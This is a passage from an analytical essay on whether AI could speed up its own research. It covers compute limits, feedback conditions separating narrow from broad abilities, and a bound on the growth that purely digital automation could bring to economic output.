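*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is the computing used for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better methods add nothing until the company gets more chips. For that it needs money, factories and electricity, and sometimes the consent of the neighbours. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

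### A faster laboratory and the same world outside

Cunningham and colleagues also give a more exact version of Reed's worry. They separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, so AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy accelerating to match.

Let *a* be the total feedback in AI research, meaning the percentage by which discovery speeds up for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Research accelerates by itself if *a* > 1. For broad abilities to accelerate as well, the condition is

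*a* + *s* > 1

where *s* describes how the benefit to broad abilities changes as methods improve. It is zero if each percentage gain in efficiency keeps helping them as much as the last one did, and negative if the help declines. If *a* is 1.3 and *s* is −0.5, the sum is 0.8. AI research then gets faster and faster, while broad abilities keep improving at a slowing percentage rate.

No one has measured *s* with real jobs. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that *s* is close to zero, because benchmark scores have risen steadily with computing over a very wide range. Reed would object, because he distrusts scores of this kind.

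*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Cunningham and Shetty, suggests that AI agents will do well at improving things like prompts, which take little compute to test, and less well at improving a model's initial training, where finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a lot. Testing a new method of continual learning probably takes a lot of compute too. If so, the discovery in step 3 that would answer Reed is among the harder ones for AI agents to make.

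However, a single discovery might be enough. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system built to improve benchmark scores could happen to find a highly sample-efficient method that lets models keep learning while in use, and that narrow progress might then quickly become broad. They think an acceleration limited to narrow abilities is more likely in the near term.

### How much could change without leaving the computer

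Even an acceleration limited to easily checked work could have broad effects. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to favour software, games and mathematics, and perhaps computational chemistry that leads to new materials. Companies already use AI agents mostly for such work. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

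Office work is harder to classify. Nearly all of it is done on a computer, but whether an email to a supplier succeeds depends on what the supplier does. Firms keep records of this work, which an AI company could use with their permission. Some office tasks, such as checking invoices, also have answers that are easy to mark.

The formula for a project that is partly physical gives a rough limit on what purely digital automation could do for the economy. Suppose a share *d* of workers do digital jobs and AI takes over all of them for free. The displaced workers move to physical jobs and do them as productively as the people already there. If the economy needs digital and physical work in fixed proportions, total output can grow to at most

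1 / (1 − *d*)

times its former level. It doubles if half of all jobs are digital, and grows tenfold only if nine-tenths are. Output per person in rich countries has grown more than tenfold since the industrial revolution. An AI that took over half the world's paid work would be close to passing Karnofsky's detailed test for transformative AI, yet on these assumptions it would bring a much smaller change than the one his rough definition has in mind.

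Both assumptions are probably too strict. People might spend more of their income on digital goods as they became cheaper, and digital researchers would invent machines that made physical work more productive.

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Erdil and Barnett expected most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and much less from automating research. They argue that research explains less of past growth than people tend to assume, because a lot of growth came from giving workers more equipment. They also think scientists' jobs involve so many practical skills that an AI able to do everything scientists do could do most other jobs too. If so, broad automation would be well under way before AI had fully automated science.

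That second point is more convincing for biology than for AI research, where experiments already run on computers. A company might automate its own laboratory years before anyone automates a hospital. Past growth is also an uncertain guide, because past research depended on a limited supply of human scientists, and nobody has seen what happens when that supply grows a thousandfold.

A transformation can also take forms other than economic growth. Karnofsky's definition covers technologies such as very advanced surveillance, which could change who holds power while adding little to output. A government with enough cameras and intercepted messages already has the physical equipment, but not enough people to watch and read everything. AI could do that work inside a data centre.
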